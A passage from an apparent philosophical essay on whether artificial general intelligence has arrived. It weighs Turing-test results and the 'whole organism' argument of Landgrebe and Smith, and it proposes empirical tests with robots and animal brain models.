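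Others argue that AGI has already arrived, including Chen, Belkin and colleagues in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment in *Nature*. The comment begins with Turing's question of whether machines can display "flexible, general cognitive competence", as Conffab's 2026 repost of its opening shows. It concludes that today's systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. A year earlier, researchers at the University of California San Diego, where most of the group works, had tested whether judges could tell a person from a program while holding five-minute typed conversations with both at the same time. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a character.

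The psychologist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, objects in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmarks measure specific abilities under controlled conditions, so success on them does not entail general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith would agree, and five minutes of typing does cover only a small part of human life.

Another objection is that the comparison treats both people and language models as black boxes, although engineers designed the models and know that they work by predicting tokens. That knowledge matters if the design gives a reason to expect failure in untested situations. But engineers can know in outline how a system works without knowing everything it can do, and a machine can meet a definition based on coping even if it works in an unfamiliar way.

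### What only the whole organism might have

Landgrebe and Smith's strongest defence of A2 is the factual claim that only a whole organism has what it takes to cope with an open world as well as people do. They can still grant that a machine may match people on any fixed list of tasks without emulating the brain. In 2026 they claimed that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system and that practical intelligence is the basis of all other intelligence, and both claims support this defence. In 2024 they also wrote that computers can never have a will. Someone looking after children in a playground, for example, uses balance and hearing, remembers what it is like to fall, and wants nobody to get hurt. If nothing else can replace all of these in every situation, an AGI would have to emulate a human being.

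Widening a task reduces the number of ways to do it, but more than one can remain. A table of answers is enough for multiplying numbers up to 12, while a program that multiplies numbers of any length needs a method. To multiply 13 by 24, most people add 10 × 24 and 3 × 24 to get 312. An older method halves 13 repeatedly, dropping remainders, to give 13, 6, 3 and 1, and doubles 24 repeatedly to give 24, 48, 96 and 192. It then adds the numbers in the second list that are paired with odd numbers in the first, and 24 + 96 + 192 is also 312. Both methods work for all whole numbers. A system that handles an unlimited range of situations therefore need not use one particular inner process, though nobody has proved that intelligence has a second method.

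The abilities of some disabled people are evidence against the strongest form of the defence. Turing mentioned Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two and became a successful author. He concluded that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. People with severe paralysis can also reason, learn and make plans. Much of the body's normal functioning is therefore unnecessary for general intelligence. But all these people have living brains, so their cases do not show that software could replace a brain.

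The claim about practical intelligence is easier to test. The authors say that no suitable training data for it could ever exist, but driverless taxis have learned a good deal of driving, a largely practical skill, from data. Skills that depend on touch would be a harder test. Researchers could send robots and people into houses they have never seen to mend a tap or help a frail person out of bed, and give both the same chance to practise beforehand.

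Models of animals could show how much of an organism matters. A simplified model of the fly brain already predicts some feeding responses. If such models, connected to bodies, dealt with unfamiliar surroundings as well as living animals do, the whole organism would matter less than the authors think. If the models kept failing until researchers added hormones, metabolism and detailed cell chemistry, A2 would gain support.

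The most direct evidence about A2 would come from AI systems that work for years among people. A2 would become more plausible if systems of many different designs all fell short at the same tasks, and more training, better memory and better sensors did not help. A single machine that coped as well as people do, with an inner design quite unlike a brain's, would refute A2.
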